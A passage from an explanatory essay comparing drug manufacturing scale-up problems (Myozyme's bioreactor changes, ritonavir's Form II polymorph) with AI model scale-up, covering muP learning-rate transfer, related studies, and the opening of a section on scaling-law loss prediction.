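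For a separate licence, Genzyme had to show only that the 2,000-litre product worked, not that it matched the old one. It had already completed a clinical trial of the larger-batch product. In October 2008, the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 1 that Genzyme had demonstrated the product's safety and effectiveness (BioCentury, *FDA panel backs Myozyme 2000 L*, 2008). They favoured approval for late-onset disease with no age limit.

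The delay affected patients. According to Technology Networks, about 160 American adults were receiving the drug for free by the time of that vote and another 50 to 100 were waiting for it, but Genzyme could not supply any more.

Genzyme never sold the 2,000-litre product in the United States. It moved production to 4,000-litre tanks in Geel, Belgium, and in May 2010 the FDA approved the enzyme from those tanks under a new name, Lumizyme. The Los Angeles Times reported that the evidence came from a trial in 90 late-onset patients. The label covered only patients aged eight or over with late-onset disease and no enlargement of the heart, a narrower group than the advisers had wanted for the earlier product. Younger children and babies continued to receive Myozyme from 160-litre tanks. Outside the United States, patients of all ages received the 4,000-litre product, still under the name Myozyme.

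### The infant trial and the 2014 decision

To extend Lumizyme to babies, Genzyme began a direct comparison in August 2012. It planned to enrol 24 infants, give each either the 160-litre or the 4,000-litre product for a year, and measure the change in the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. In two years the trial enrolled and treated four infants, three on the 160-litre product and one on the 4,000-litre product, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015). At that rate, full enrolment would have taken 12 years.

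On 1 August 2014, the FDA approved Lumizyme for all Pompe patients, and Genzyme stopped the trial because it no longer had a purpose. Only two infants had completed the year, both on the 160-litre product. The European Medicines Agency concluded that the trial could not show whether the products were comparable. Even in a full trial, differences in medical care could have affected the result, because US infants received one product and infants elsewhere received the other.

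The FDA based its decision on other evidence. Genzyme's *United States Pompe Community Update, August 1, 2014* (2014) lists biochemical analysis and a trial in Taiwan in patients with the infantile form, with supporting data from the ADVANCE trial, which switched US patients from the 160-litre product to the 4,000-litre one. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2016) gives the final ADVANCE results, which came after the decision. Of the 113 patients treated, 72 had started treatment before their first birthday. A year after the switch, 83.7% of the patients assessed were stable or had improved, and 17 had worsened.

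ADVANCE makes a large loss of effect unlikely. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether those 17 patients would have declined anyway. It also enrolled only patients who were at least a year old and had already received the 160-litre product, so it left out untreated babies, for whom the question was most urgent. The Taiwan trial and the biochemical analysis therefore mattered more as evidence.

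BioCentury reported that the FDA now described the 160-litre and 4,000-litre products as "chemically and biochemically comparable". The FDA's 2008 decision concerned the 2,000-litre product, so this later judgment does not show that the earlier one was wrong. Genzyme had since changed the factory as well as the tank, and the European Medicines Agency's record of the European licence lists changes to the manufacture of the active substance in 2009 and 2010. The public evidence does not show whether the newer process produced sugars closer to the original ones or the FDA became satisfied that the remaining differences did not matter.

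### Why the process description was not enough

Genzyme used the same cell line and the same main steps at 160 and 2,000 litres, but in 2008 the FDA found a difference between the products. In 2014 it accepted that they were comparable only after seeing measurements of the enzyme and results from patients. An AI developer who follows the same training recipe at a larger size similarly needs to examine the resulting model. However, AI developers scale up in order to change the product, so they can ask for comparability only in the properties they want to preserve.

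Testing a product reveals a difference only if the tests measure the right property. Batches of Myozyme from both scales had sialic acid contents in the same range and performed alike in Genzyme's laboratory comparisons. Differences appeared only when the company injected the enzyme into mice, and the property that Genzyme thought responsible could not fully account for them.

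## Ritonavir: a crystal form that appeared after two years of production

Abbott Laboratories had almost the opposite problem from Genzyme's with ritonavir, an HIV drug. Its routine test caught the first bad batches, but within weeks the company could no longer make good ones.

Chemists can completely describe a molecule as small as ritonavir. The bad capsules contained exactly the same molecule as the good ones, but the molecules packed together differently as a solid.

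Abbott applied for US approval of ritonavir in December 1995 and launched it in 1996 as Norvir, both as a liquid and as a capsule with a semisolid filling. The company's own account, *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs on the Late Stages* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000), reports that its chemists knew of only one crystal form when Abbott applied, although they had looked for others.

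Abbott then made about 240 batches of capsules that all passed the dissolution test, which measures how well the drug dissolves, but the next ten failed. Lichter, one of Abbott's manufacturing directors, stressed in *Norvir Advisory* (1998), a talk to patients' advocates, that the earlier results had shown no trend and given "no early warning". He dated the first failures to late May or early June 1998, while Chemburkar and colleagues put them in early 1998. About 70,000 people were taking ritonavir at the time, mostly as capsules.

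### Two crystals of one molecule

Polymorphs are different crystals of the same substance, as graphite and diamond are of carbon. Abbott called its original crystal Form I and the new one Form II. The molecules in Form II have a more complete set of hydrogen bonds, the attractions that hold neighbouring molecules together, so the crystal is more stable and less of it dissolves. Chemburkar and colleagues measured the solubility of both forms, in milligrams per millilitre:

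| Solvent | Temperature | Form I | Form II | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol with about 1% water | 5°C | 90 | 19 | 4.7 |
| Ethanol with 15% water | 5°C | 294 | 61 | 4.8 |
| Ethyl acetate | 25°C | 14.87 | 5.45 | 2.7 |
| Ethyl acetate | 70°C | 1,250 | 825 | 1.5 |

The capsule filling was a solution that held almost as much drug as can stay dissolved next to Form I crystals (nearly saturated), but far more than can stay dissolved next to Form II crystals (heavily supersaturated). In the ethanol listed in the first row, a solution with 90 milligrams per millilitre is in balance with Form I. If a Form II crystal gets in, drug crystallizes until only 19 milligrams per millilitre stay dissolved. The crystallized drug doesn't benefit patients because the body can't absorb ritonavir in that form.

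Abbott had reason to think its capsules were safe from this, since dissolved molecules keep no trace of the crystal they came from. According to guidance presented at a 1997 ICH conference, there was "little scientific rationale for polymorph control" in a drug sold as a solution. The guidance did not account for the possibility that a less soluble crystal might form in the solution. Eugene Sun, who headed Abbott's antiviral work, admitted that the company had believed such a change was impossible in the semisolid filling.

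### Nucleation and seeds

The filling could stay supersaturated for years because nucleation, the start of a new crystal, is difficult. Molecules in solution constantly clump together and separate. A small clump usually redissolves because most of its molecules are at the surface, where they have few neighbours to hold them. A clump becomes more likely to grow than to dissolve only if it happens to pass a critical size.

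It was especially hard for Form II crystals to start forming because the ritonavir molecule has to change shape to fit into them. According to *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance* (Sacchi, Wright and colleagues, 2024), one group of atoms must twist into an arrangement about 30 kilojoules per mole higher in energy than the usual one, crossing a barrier of about 90 kilojoules per mole. Few dissolved molecules have the right shape at any moment. Form I uses the usual shape, so it normally crystallises first even though it is less stable.

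A seed is a bit of crystal already past the critical size, so molecules can attach to it without nucleation. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) reports that one part per million of Form II could make a ritonavir solution crystallise as Form II, and calculates that a speck too small to see could contain up to ten billion seeds.

The same ingredients and settings could therefore produce either crystal, depending on whether a seed of Form II was present. Abbott developed its process before anyone knew such seeds existed, so its experiments did not show that their absence mattered.

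### How Form II spread

When the first line failed, Abbott moved production to a second one, and Form II appeared there too. The company fitted that line with new tanks, pipes and air filters, but the first batch of capsules contained crystals. It then rebuilt the original line, which also failed. It began building a plant in Puerto Rico and abandoned it after learning how poorly Form II dissolved. Lichter estimated that within five or six weeks the new form had reached every place that handled the product.

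The laboratories also found that, within days of receiving samples of Form II, they could make nothing else. A team that had worked with Form II then visited Abbott's factory in Italy, where no one had detected it. Soon afterwards, large amounts of it appeared there. Lichter found it inconceivable that the sites had each produced Form II independently. Chemburkar and colleagues leave open the possibility that the timing in Italy was a coincidence, but the timing and the sensitivity to seeds together make contamination by far the likelier explanation.

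Abbott could discard its bad capsules, but for months it could not replace them, and it had to move patients to the unpleasant-tasting liquid.

### The search for a cause

Abbott looked for a cause of the failures in the manufacture of the drug substance. Chemburkar and colleagues found no correlation between the appearance of Form II and the drug's potency, pH, non-crystalline content, or total or individual impurities.

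That result is weaker than it sounds, because the many failed lots may represent only one independent event. If a single nucleation event produced the first seeds and contamination spread them, the later failures depended on where the seeds ended up and hardly at all on the properties of each lot.

Abbott's only significant process change was an extra wash before the final crystallisation, added to remove some impurities. At least 12 lots made with the new wash had gone into capsules that passed, so Chemburkar and colleagues concluded that the wash could not be directly responsible. It may still have made the event more likely. If the wash had raised the risk to 5% per lot, 12 lots in a row would pass 54% of the time.

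Three years after the failures, Abbott's scientists suggested in *Ritonavir* (Bauer, Spanton and colleagues, 2001) that a breakdown product of the drug had probably acted as a template for Form II. They described Form II as very hard to nucleate except in a highly supersaturated solution. Bučar and colleagues explain that the breakdown product has a shape similar to the twisted ritonavir molecule in Form II and dissolves less readily than ritonavir. It could have crystallised first in a solution that had lost some solvent, and Form II could then have nucleated on its surface. Bases speed up the breakdown reaction, and the extra wash used a base, potassium carbonate. The wash could conceivably have helped trigger Form II, though Abbott did not establish a link.

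Sacchi and colleagues raise another possibility, that mechanical action in the factory made the first seeds. They turned Form I into Form II within minutes by grinding it in a ball mill with a little solvent, but they concede that this explanation would be difficult to verify. Chemburkar and colleagues called the origin of Form II "highly debatable", and it is still uncertain.

### Why small experiments miss rare events

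Nucleation is partly a matter of chance, so identical experiments can have different results. Suppose it happens at random at a constant average rate J, per litre of solution per hour. A volume V held for a time t will then produce JVt nuclei on average, and the probability of at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−JVt)

*Developing a Vial-Scale Methodology for the Measurement of Nucleation Kinetics* (Chen, Deck and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this model in which the rate and volume change as the solvent evaporates.

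Suppose J is 0.00001 per litre-hour. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments during development, each holding one litre of solution for ten hours, accumulates 1,000 litre-hours and has about a 1% chance of seeing the event. A single 2,000-litre production batch held for ten hours amounts to 20,000 litre-hours and has about an 18% chance. The laboratory would need about 30,000 of these experiments for a 95% chance of seeing the event before production.

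This calculation applies to rare events in general and is not Abbott's explanation of what happened. At the rate chosen here, a company would have an 86% chance of seeing the new crystal form in its first ten batches, but Abbott made about 240 without seeing it.

The formula also assumes that the rate grows in proportion to volume. Sear (2014), in *Quantitative studies of crystal nucleation at constant supersaturation*, describes an experiment in which this held well: water droplets with about 17 times the volume of smaller ones froze about 16.5 times as fast. But nucleation almost always begins on a surface, typically that of a poorly understood impurity. A factory's solution may contain impurities that the laboratory's does not. J then differs between the two, and the laboratory result is even less informative about production.

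Passing batches provide the same kind of limited evidence. If the risk is one in 1,000 per batch, a company has a 79% chance of making 240 good batches in a row. It then has a 63% chance of at least one event in the next 1,000. That risk would be tolerable for most defects, because each event spoils one batch, but a single event was enough to stop ritonavir capsule production everywhere.

Abbott's record of in-range parameters and good capsules showed that the process could make Form I, but not that Form I was the only stable crystal form, or even the most stable one. Engineers can calculate the threshold for thermal runaway from measurements in a small vessel because they know which reaction to measure, but Abbott had no Form II to measure. AI developers have a similar problem with an ability that is absent from all their proxy models.

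### How Abbott recovered

Abbott tried to eliminate Form II, then accepted that it could not. It already had a different product, a soft elastic capsule, under review at the FDA, and it modified the filling so that the drug would stay dissolved whether the raw material was Form I, Form II or a mixture. The FDA approved the new capsule in 1999. Bučar and colleagues put the company's lost revenue at more than $250 million.

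The new capsule did not need a particular crystal form, but Abbott still preferred Form I. Form I dissolved faster during manufacture, and half of the lots that crystallised as Form II failed for other reasons, such as leftover solvent or an impurity trapped in the crystals.

The chemists first checked that Form II's crystal structure had no lasting effect once it was dissolved. They dissolved Form II, sealed the solution against contamination and added seeds of Form I, and only Form I crystallized. They next set out to make Form I reliably in laboratories full of Form II seeds. Adding enough Form I seeds to make up as much as half the batch might have worked but would have halved the output.

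Chemburkar and colleagues got the same effect with far less seed. For each kilogram of drug, they stirred 5 grams of Form I seeds into heptane, a liquid in which ritonavir barely dissolves, then added a hot solution of the drug through a filter over at least two hours. Each small portion of solution met a relatively large number of seeds, and the crystals that formed became seeds for the next portion. The method worked even when all the starting material was Form II.

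The choice of solvent also mattered. The team contaminated Form I with 1% Form II and stirred it in solvent for 21 hours. More than 90% of the ritonavir became Form II when the solvent was two parts ethyl acetate to one part heptane, but it remained mostly Form I when the proportions were reversed. Abbott later developed one factory process that kept Form II below 3% and another that made only Form II.

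### Looking for forms that no one has seen

When someone asked in October 1998 whether there might be a Form III, Abbott's consultant could not rule it out. Byrn (1998), also in *Norvir Advisory*, reports that the company had gone back to Form I in a setting free of seed crystals and repeated its search for Form II. The chemists did not find it, even though they knew it existed.

Parent, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Ritonavir Form III*, grew a third form by melting the drug and holding it at 80°C. A team at AbbVie, the company that took over Abbott's drug research, also grew it at about the same time. Another group had made it in 2014 but mistaken it for a different form. Form III poses no threat like that of Form II. Parent, Smit and colleagues (2026), in *Crystal Structure of Ritonavir Form IV and Thermodynamic Relationships between Ritonavir Polymorphs*, found that Form II is the most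 stable of the four known polymorphs.

Chemists can now also use computers to calculate the energy of many possible crystal packings without waiting for any of them to nucleate. Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025) did this for ritonavir in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* and found that Form II was the most stable structure, 1.62 kilojoules per mole below Form I. The ratio of two forms' solubilities is roughly e^(ΔG/RT), where ΔG is their energy difference, so Form II should be about half as soluble as Form I at room temperature. That difference would have been enough to warn Abbott, whose capsules had almost no margin for lower solubility.

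The method could not have found Form III, whose repeating unit contains four separate molecules, because there are too many possible arrangements to search. It also can't predict when a crystal will appear, which might be in the next batch or never. Neumann and van de Streek (2018), in *How many ritonavir cases are there still out there?*, used predictions for 41 compounds to estimate that between 15% and 45% of small-molecule drugs on the market have a more stable form not yet observed. The range is wide, and their company sells such predictions. Even if the estimate is right, most of these drugs have evidently not had the problem that ritonavir did.

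Iuzzolino and colleagues argue that a warning of this kind would have led Abbott to run more experiments and to choose a filling that could tolerate Form II. Abbott could have chosen such a filling without first finding the crystal.

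## Learning rates tuned on a 40-million-parameter model and used at 6.7 billion

Abbott could not plan for Form II because its chemists did not know it existed. The learning rate is easier to plan for because AI developers know that it matters, can test different values on a small model with little compute, and have a theory of how it should change with size. That theory led to muP (maximal update parametrization), a set of rules that lets developers tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), researchers tuned settings on a model with about 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion.

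### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A hidden unit is one of the *n* numbers that a layer passes to the next. It is a weighted sum of the *n* numbers from the layer before:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights are random before training, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Developers usually give the starting weights a variance of 1/n, which keeps h about the same size at any width.

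The gradient for each of a unit's *n* weights is its input multiplied by a factor that all the weights share. For the same inputs, the weight changes therefore all push h in the same direction and add up. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, one step changes h by about *n*η.

At a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes h by about 0.26 in a model of width 256 and by about 4.1 in a model of width 4,096. Since h starts at a size of about 1, the change is modest in the narrower model but about four times the original value in the wider one. Dividing the wider model's learning rate by 16 brings the change back to about 0.26. The rate for hidden weights should therefore fall as 1/n, where n is the width.

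*μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule in a different way. Suppose a developer widens a trained model by replacing every hidden unit with *k* copies. Each unit in the next layer now receives *k* copies of every input, so dividing its weights by *k* leaves the sum unchanged. For the two models to keep producing the same outputs as training continues, the weight changes must also be *k* times smaller, which with Adam means dividing the learning rate for hidden weights by *k*. But the copied model gains nothing from its extra width. A useful wide model starts from independent random weights, and the copying argument doesn't prove that its best learning rate will follow the same rule.

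Dividing every learning rate by *n* would make the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of *n* numbers, learn too slowly. The model looks up each of those numbers as a single weight rather than summing over the width, so the number's change per step does not grow as the model widens. At a sixteenth of the learning rate, the embedding would learn sixteen times more slowly.

Ordinary training uses one learning rate for the whole model, so the best value is a compromise that shifts with width. In one test in *Tensor Programs V*, the best rate for a simple image classifier shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the widest network trained very badly or not at all at the narrowest network's best rate. Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, found a tenfold shift between widths of only 128 and 256 in small image models. They tried just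 five rates, so that figure is approximate, but it is well above the twofold change the 1/n rule predicts.

### The muP rules

Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived muP in earlier theoretical work on infinitely wide networks, and *Tensor Programs V* extended it to Adam. The aim is for every set of weights to change as much as possible at each step without making the numbers inside the network grow with width. For Adam, the rules are:

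| Part of the model | Starting variance | Learning rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Constant | Constant | Lets the embedding learn at full speed at any width |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n | Keeps each unit's value, and its change per step, about the same size |
| Output weights | 1/n² | 1/n | Stops the scores for possible next tokens from growing with width |

Standard settings give the output weights a starting variance of 1/n for a layer with n inputs. That variance is suitable only if the products of weights and inputs keep cancelling when they are summed. Training aligns the weights with the inputs, so each weight has to be about 1/n in size, which means a variance of 1/n².

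muP makes a similar correction to attention, the part of the model that decides how much each earlier token matters to the current one. Attention compares two lists of *d* numbers by multiplying them in pairs and adding the products. Developers usually divide the total by √d, which suits unrelated lists. Training makes the lists related, so muP divides by *d*.

Under these rules, a learning rate of 0.006 at width 256 becomes 0.000375 for the hidden and output weights at width 4,096, and stays at 0.006 for the embedding. The developer tunes one base rate on the small model and uses the rules to calculate the others, much as a drug company might specify a shear rate and calculate the stirring speed for each tank.

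The scaling rules depend on one another, like the parameter ranges in a design space. If a developer scales one setting wrongly, the best values of the others shift to compensate, and the shift grows as the model widens.

muP is easy to apply incorrectly, so *Tensor Programs V* recommends a check. The developer trains models of many widths for a few steps, which takes little compute even for a wide model, and measures the typical size of the numbers in each layer. If any of these sizes grows or shrinks steadily with width, the code contains an error.

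### The 2022 test

The target was a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The proxy had the same design but a width of only 256, which gave it about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer. The researchers tried random combinations of six settings: the learning rate, the scale of the starting weights, and four multipliers that strengthen or weaken particular parts of the network.

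The researchers trained 467 proxies, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion. Of these runs, 101 diverged and did not finish, as one would expect from a search that covered a thousandfold range of learning rates. The learning rate and the starting scale mattered most, and the researchers set them to 0.006 and 2.5. They also set the embedding multiplier to 10 and left the other three multipliers at 1.

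Together the proxies processed about 3.3 trillion tokens, 11 times the target's 300 billion. But the computation needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the whole search took only about 7% as much computation as the target run.

The researchers compared the result with two published GPT-3 models and with a 6.7-billion-parameter model that they retrained using GPT-3's original settings. HellaSwag asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA asks it to supply a passage's last word. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

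| Measure | muP, 6.7 billion | Retrained, 6.7 billion | Published, 6.7 billion | Published, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |

The muP model beat both models of its own size on most tests and was comparable overall to the published 13-billion-parameter model. It did worse on LAMBADA when the question came with examples, even though its validation loss was lower than the retrained model's.

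These results do not isolate the effect of muP. The retrained model used a different type of attention by mistake, which the researchers discovered only after they had finished. The muP run repeatedly diverged in the 16-bit number format that GPT-3 had used, because some gradients were too small for the format to represent. The researchers switched the muP model to 32 bits but lacked the resources to repeat the retrained model's run in 32 bits. The muP model's learning rate also fell in a straight line during training, a schedule that had worked better on the proxies, while the retrained model's followed a curve.

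No one searched for the best learning rate at 6.7 billion parameters, so the test showed that the transferred settings were good but not that they were the best available.

A smaller experiment in *Tensor Programs V* is better controlled. The researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter translation model in two ways, using the same amount of computation for each. They tested either five combinations of settings on the model itself or 64 on a proxy with a quarter of its width, using muP to transfer the settings. Across 25 repetitions of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with muP and 35.00 with direct tuning. The muP results were also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. When the researchers copied settings from the proxy without muP, training diverged. Direct tuning gave slightly better results when both methods tested the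 same small number of combinations, so the proxy's advantage was that it allowed more combinations to be tested with the same computation.

### What the researchers did not promise

muP's theory covers width. *Tensor Programs V* also reports that settings generally transferred across depth, batch size, length of text and training time, but as an experimental finding with exceptions. The best scale for the starting weights did not transfer well across depth, and in one common design of language model nothing transferred across depth reliably.

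The proxy also has to be big enough. As rough minimums, the researchers suggest a width of 256, 4 layers, 32 sequences per batch, 128 tokens per sequence and 5,000 training steps. Below these, the best settings for the proxy may differ from those for the target.

The researchers listed dropout and weight decay as settings that do not transfer. Both help prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and does worse on new text. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The right amount of each depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size, and muP's rules do not account for the data. For the same reason, they warned that settings might not carry over to a different dataset or task.

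### Measuring how well a setting transfers

A developer who has fitted a rule to past runs can always redefine the learning rate so that its best value looks constant. A constant value is therefore poor evidence that the next extrapolation will work. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, propose three measures that can distinguish good schemes from bad ones. They write ν for the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, so that adding 1 to ν doubles the rate, and describe the loss near the best rate as:

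L = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½·C·n^γ·(ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))²

The first two terms give the loss at the best learning rate. This loss falls towards L∞ as the model widens. The last term is the penalty for using a different learning rate. The best value of ν approaches ν∞ as width increases, and β determines how quickly. The exponent γ describes whether the penalty for a given error gets larger or smaller with width.

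One measure is the average squared difference between this formula and the observed losses. A large error means that the losses are erratic, so extrapolating from them is risky. Another is how far the scheme's L∞ lies above the lowest among the schemes compared, since a scheme could transfer perfectly and still produce poor models. The third is an exponent:

κ = α − 2β + γ

Suppose a developer misses the best learning rate by an amount equal to the remaining drift, B·n^(−β). The penalty is then proportional to n^(γ−2β), and the improvement still available from extra width is proportional to n^(−α). The ratio of the penalty to the improvement is proportional to n^κ, where κ = α + γ − 2β. As the model widens, the mistake matters less if κ is negative and more if κ is positive.

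For example, if α = 0.5, γ = 0 and β = 1, then κ = −1.5, and a model 16 times as wide has a ratio 1/64 as large. If β is only 0.1, then κ = 0.3, and the same increase in width more than doubles the ratio. But κ applies only to errors that shrink along with the drift. If a developer's rate is always wrong by a factor of two, the ratio grows fourfold in both cases.

Kalra and Barkeshli trained language models with widths from 128 to 2,048 using AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. The largest model had about a billion parameters. They measured a κ of −2.64 for muP. The sign of κ is more reliable than its size, because when the best learning rate hardly changes, both a very small β and a very large one fit the data. Kalra and Barkeshli prefer the large one, which makes κ strongly negative.

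Standard settings did better than muP's reputation would suggest. Their κ was also strongly negative, and their loss at large width was only slightly worse than muP's. But their losses were harder to predict. The fit error was about three times as large as muP's because unstable training made the losses erratic.

### The importance of the embedding

The standard settings in this study divided every layer's learning rate by *n*, so they included muP's rule for hidden weights. They still differed from muP in four ways: the embedding's learning rate, the starting variance of the output weights, the attention divisor, and the learning rate of the normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network at a steady size. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these four choices.

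Most of muP's advantage came from the embedding's learning rate. Removing the division by *n* from that rate, with no other change, made the standard settings match muP on all three measures. Lowering the embedding's learning rate in a muP model brought the instability back. The timing also mattered. Lowering the rate early in a muP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and raising it early in a standard run removed the instability.

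The starting variance of the output weights made almost no difference, although muP's derivation treats it carefully. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that warm-up, the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training, compensates for it. Their results are weak evidence about how the attention rule affects scaling, because they kept *d* at 64 for every width. Changing the divisor from √d to *d* therefore only divided the attention scores by a further constant factor of 8.

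*Tensor Programs V* had already warned that lowering every learning rate would leave the embeddings of wide models almost untrained. That explains why the embeddings learn slowly, but not why a layer that learns too slowly should make the whole model unstable, a result Kalra and Barkeshli found surprising. muP's derivation also assumes that the number of training steps is small compared with the width, and that changes in the weights align fully with the inputs. Real runs have far more steps than units, and the alignment is low early in training and never complete. The standard theory therefore does not fully explain why muP works in these experiments.

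The study used one dataset, one depth and a single random seed for each configuration, so researchers still need to check whether the embedding matters as much in frontier models.

### Longer training and weight decay

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A model that is 16 times as wide as another of the same depth has about 256 times as many parameters. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the batch size stays fixed, the wider model needs about 256 times as many training steps.

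This causes trouble for weight decay. With AdamW, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay setting. The usual muP convention holds the wrong quantity constant because it keeps that fraction the same at every width, which makes the total shrinkage 256 times as large over 256 times as many steps.

Kalra and Barkeshli saw the effect when they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. Without weight decay, κ was negative for most combinations of settings. Increasing the decay raised κ to about zero, so greater width no longer reduced the penalty for a wrong learning rate. They then tried scaling the fraction as 1/n². The best learning rate moved less, but the penalty for missing it still changed with width, and they left finding the right rule to future work.

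### A fitted formula does better

A developer can also measure the best learning rate at several model sizes and fit a formula to the results, without relying on a theory. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with muP on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

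Zhou and colleagues trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters at a range of learning rates. For model size N and number of training tokens D, they found that the best rate was proportional to:

N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

The best rate therefore falls by about 40% with ten times as many parameters and by about 55% with ten times as much text. The original muP rules don't account for the amount of text. In the 2022 test, the researchers tuned on 4 billion and 16 billion tokens, saw similar results and used the same rate for 300 billion. This formula would make the best rate for 300 billion tokens about a fifth of the best rate for 4 billion. The two studies used different architectures and schedules for lowering the learning rate, so the figure may not apply to the 2022 run, but that run could well have used too high a rate.

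For the muP runs, Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning rate and starting weights on a model with 2 billion parameters. They added rules from later research to cover depth, weight decay, training length and experts. They then trained target models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula gave better results than muP at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the formula scored 43.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 42.2% for the muP model. On a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% with the formula and 40.6% with muP.

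Changes in model design since 2022 may be part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurements that *Tensor Programs V* had used to show numbers growing with width under standard settings, and found no such growth. Their models normalised the queries and keys that attention compares, as many recent designs do. When they left this normalisation out of the calculation, the attention scores grew with width, as the earlier paper had described. They also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding, the hidden weights and other parts of the model, and gained almost nothing over a single rate.

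Kalra and Barkeshli did find the embedding's rate decisive, but they examined what happens when it shrinks with width along with all the other rates. Zhou and colleagues started from a single rate that they had already tuned for each size, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The comparison is weaker evidence against muP than the scores alone would suggest. The fitted formula drew on models of up to 3 billion parameters, three-quarters the size of the smaller target, so it didn't have to extrapolate far. The muP runs combined several newer rules, and an error in any of them could have lowered the scores by a point or two. Even so, muP's main selling point is that it makes direct measurement at larger sizes unnecessary, and here the formula based on such measurements scored higher.

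### Experts and depth

muP is hard to apply to mixture-of-experts models because adding experts makes a layer larger and also reduces the data each expert is trained on. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 8 for each token, each expert processes about an eighth of the text. Doubling the number of experts while still using 8 per token halves that share.

Peng, Dibua and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-muE*, split the problem into two steps. They first match an ordinary layer to a mixture in which every expert is active, using muP with the combined width of the active experts. They then reduce the number of active experts. This cuts the text each expert processes per step, which alone would lower the best learning rate. It also cuts the text each expert processes over the whole run by the same factor, which alone would raise the best learning rate. In their approximation, the two effects cancel.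 Peng and colleagues report that the best settings drifted only slightly in language models and in models that generate images and video. The argument assumes that the model spreads tokens evenly among its experts.

Increasing depth creates a separate difficulty because each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the model, so a deeper model adds up more contributions. Zhou and colleagues adopted one remedy missing from the original muP, scaling each contribution down in proportion to the increase in depth.

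Hou and colleagues show what can happen without one. They tuned a muP learning rate on a 12-block image model, using a set of small pictures, and applied it to four larger models trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. They compared the results with models whose learning rate and weight decay they had tuned directly on ImageNet:

| Model | Blocks | Accuracy with muP | Accuracy with direct tuning | Shortfall |
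|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 12 | 79.2% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| ViT-B | 12 | 79.8% | 80.1% | 0.3 |
| Swin-T | 12 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 1.0 |
| Swin-B | 24 | 79.9% | 82.5% | 2.6 |

The rate transferred tolerably to the three models with the same number of blocks as the proxy, but poorly to Swin-B, which has twice as many. Swin-B's accuracy stalled midway through training and recovered as the learning rate fell, which suggests the steps were too large. All four models faced the same change of data, so depth is the most likely cause. But the evidence comes from one deep model and one random seed, and Hou and colleagues were testing muP as a rival to their own method. In 2022, muP settings had transferred from a 10-layer proxy to BERT-large, a deeper language model, and beaten its published results. Settings can therefore transfer to a deeper model, but a developer can't rely on their doing so.

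### A scale-independent parameter, under conditions

In ICH's terms, muP comes close to making the base learning rate a scale-independent parameter. Its acceptable range stays about the same as a model widens, provided that the proxy is large enough and that the depth, data and weight-decay scaling stay within what researchers have tested. Without such rules, copying settings between widths often made training diverge.

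muP would not justify treating a whole training recipe as scale-independent, because a frontier developer typically increases width, depth, text and the number of experts together. The 2022 run also failed at first for a reason outside muP's rules, the number format. A verification protocol for such a run would have to list each of these changes as a separate risk.

The method in *Tensor Programs V* is useful only if the proxy is wide enough that its best learning rate has stopped changing as width increases, yet narrow enough that the larger model is much better. Experiments show that such widths exist, although the researchers could not explain why. A proxy and its target can therefore share a best learning rate while differing greatly in what they can do, so a successful transfer is not by itself evidence of how the target will behave.

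## GPT-4: predicting the final training loss from far smaller runs

muP gives a developer settings for the target run but does not forecast its result. For that, developers use scaling laws. OpenAI used one to forecast the loss of GPT-4, its 2023 language model, from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### A power law with a floor

The usual formula is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

L is the final loss of a run that uses compute C. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. It is above zero because no model could always guess the next word of a text. The other term is the excess loss, which shrinks as C grows. A is its size when C is 1, and b determines how fast it shrinks.

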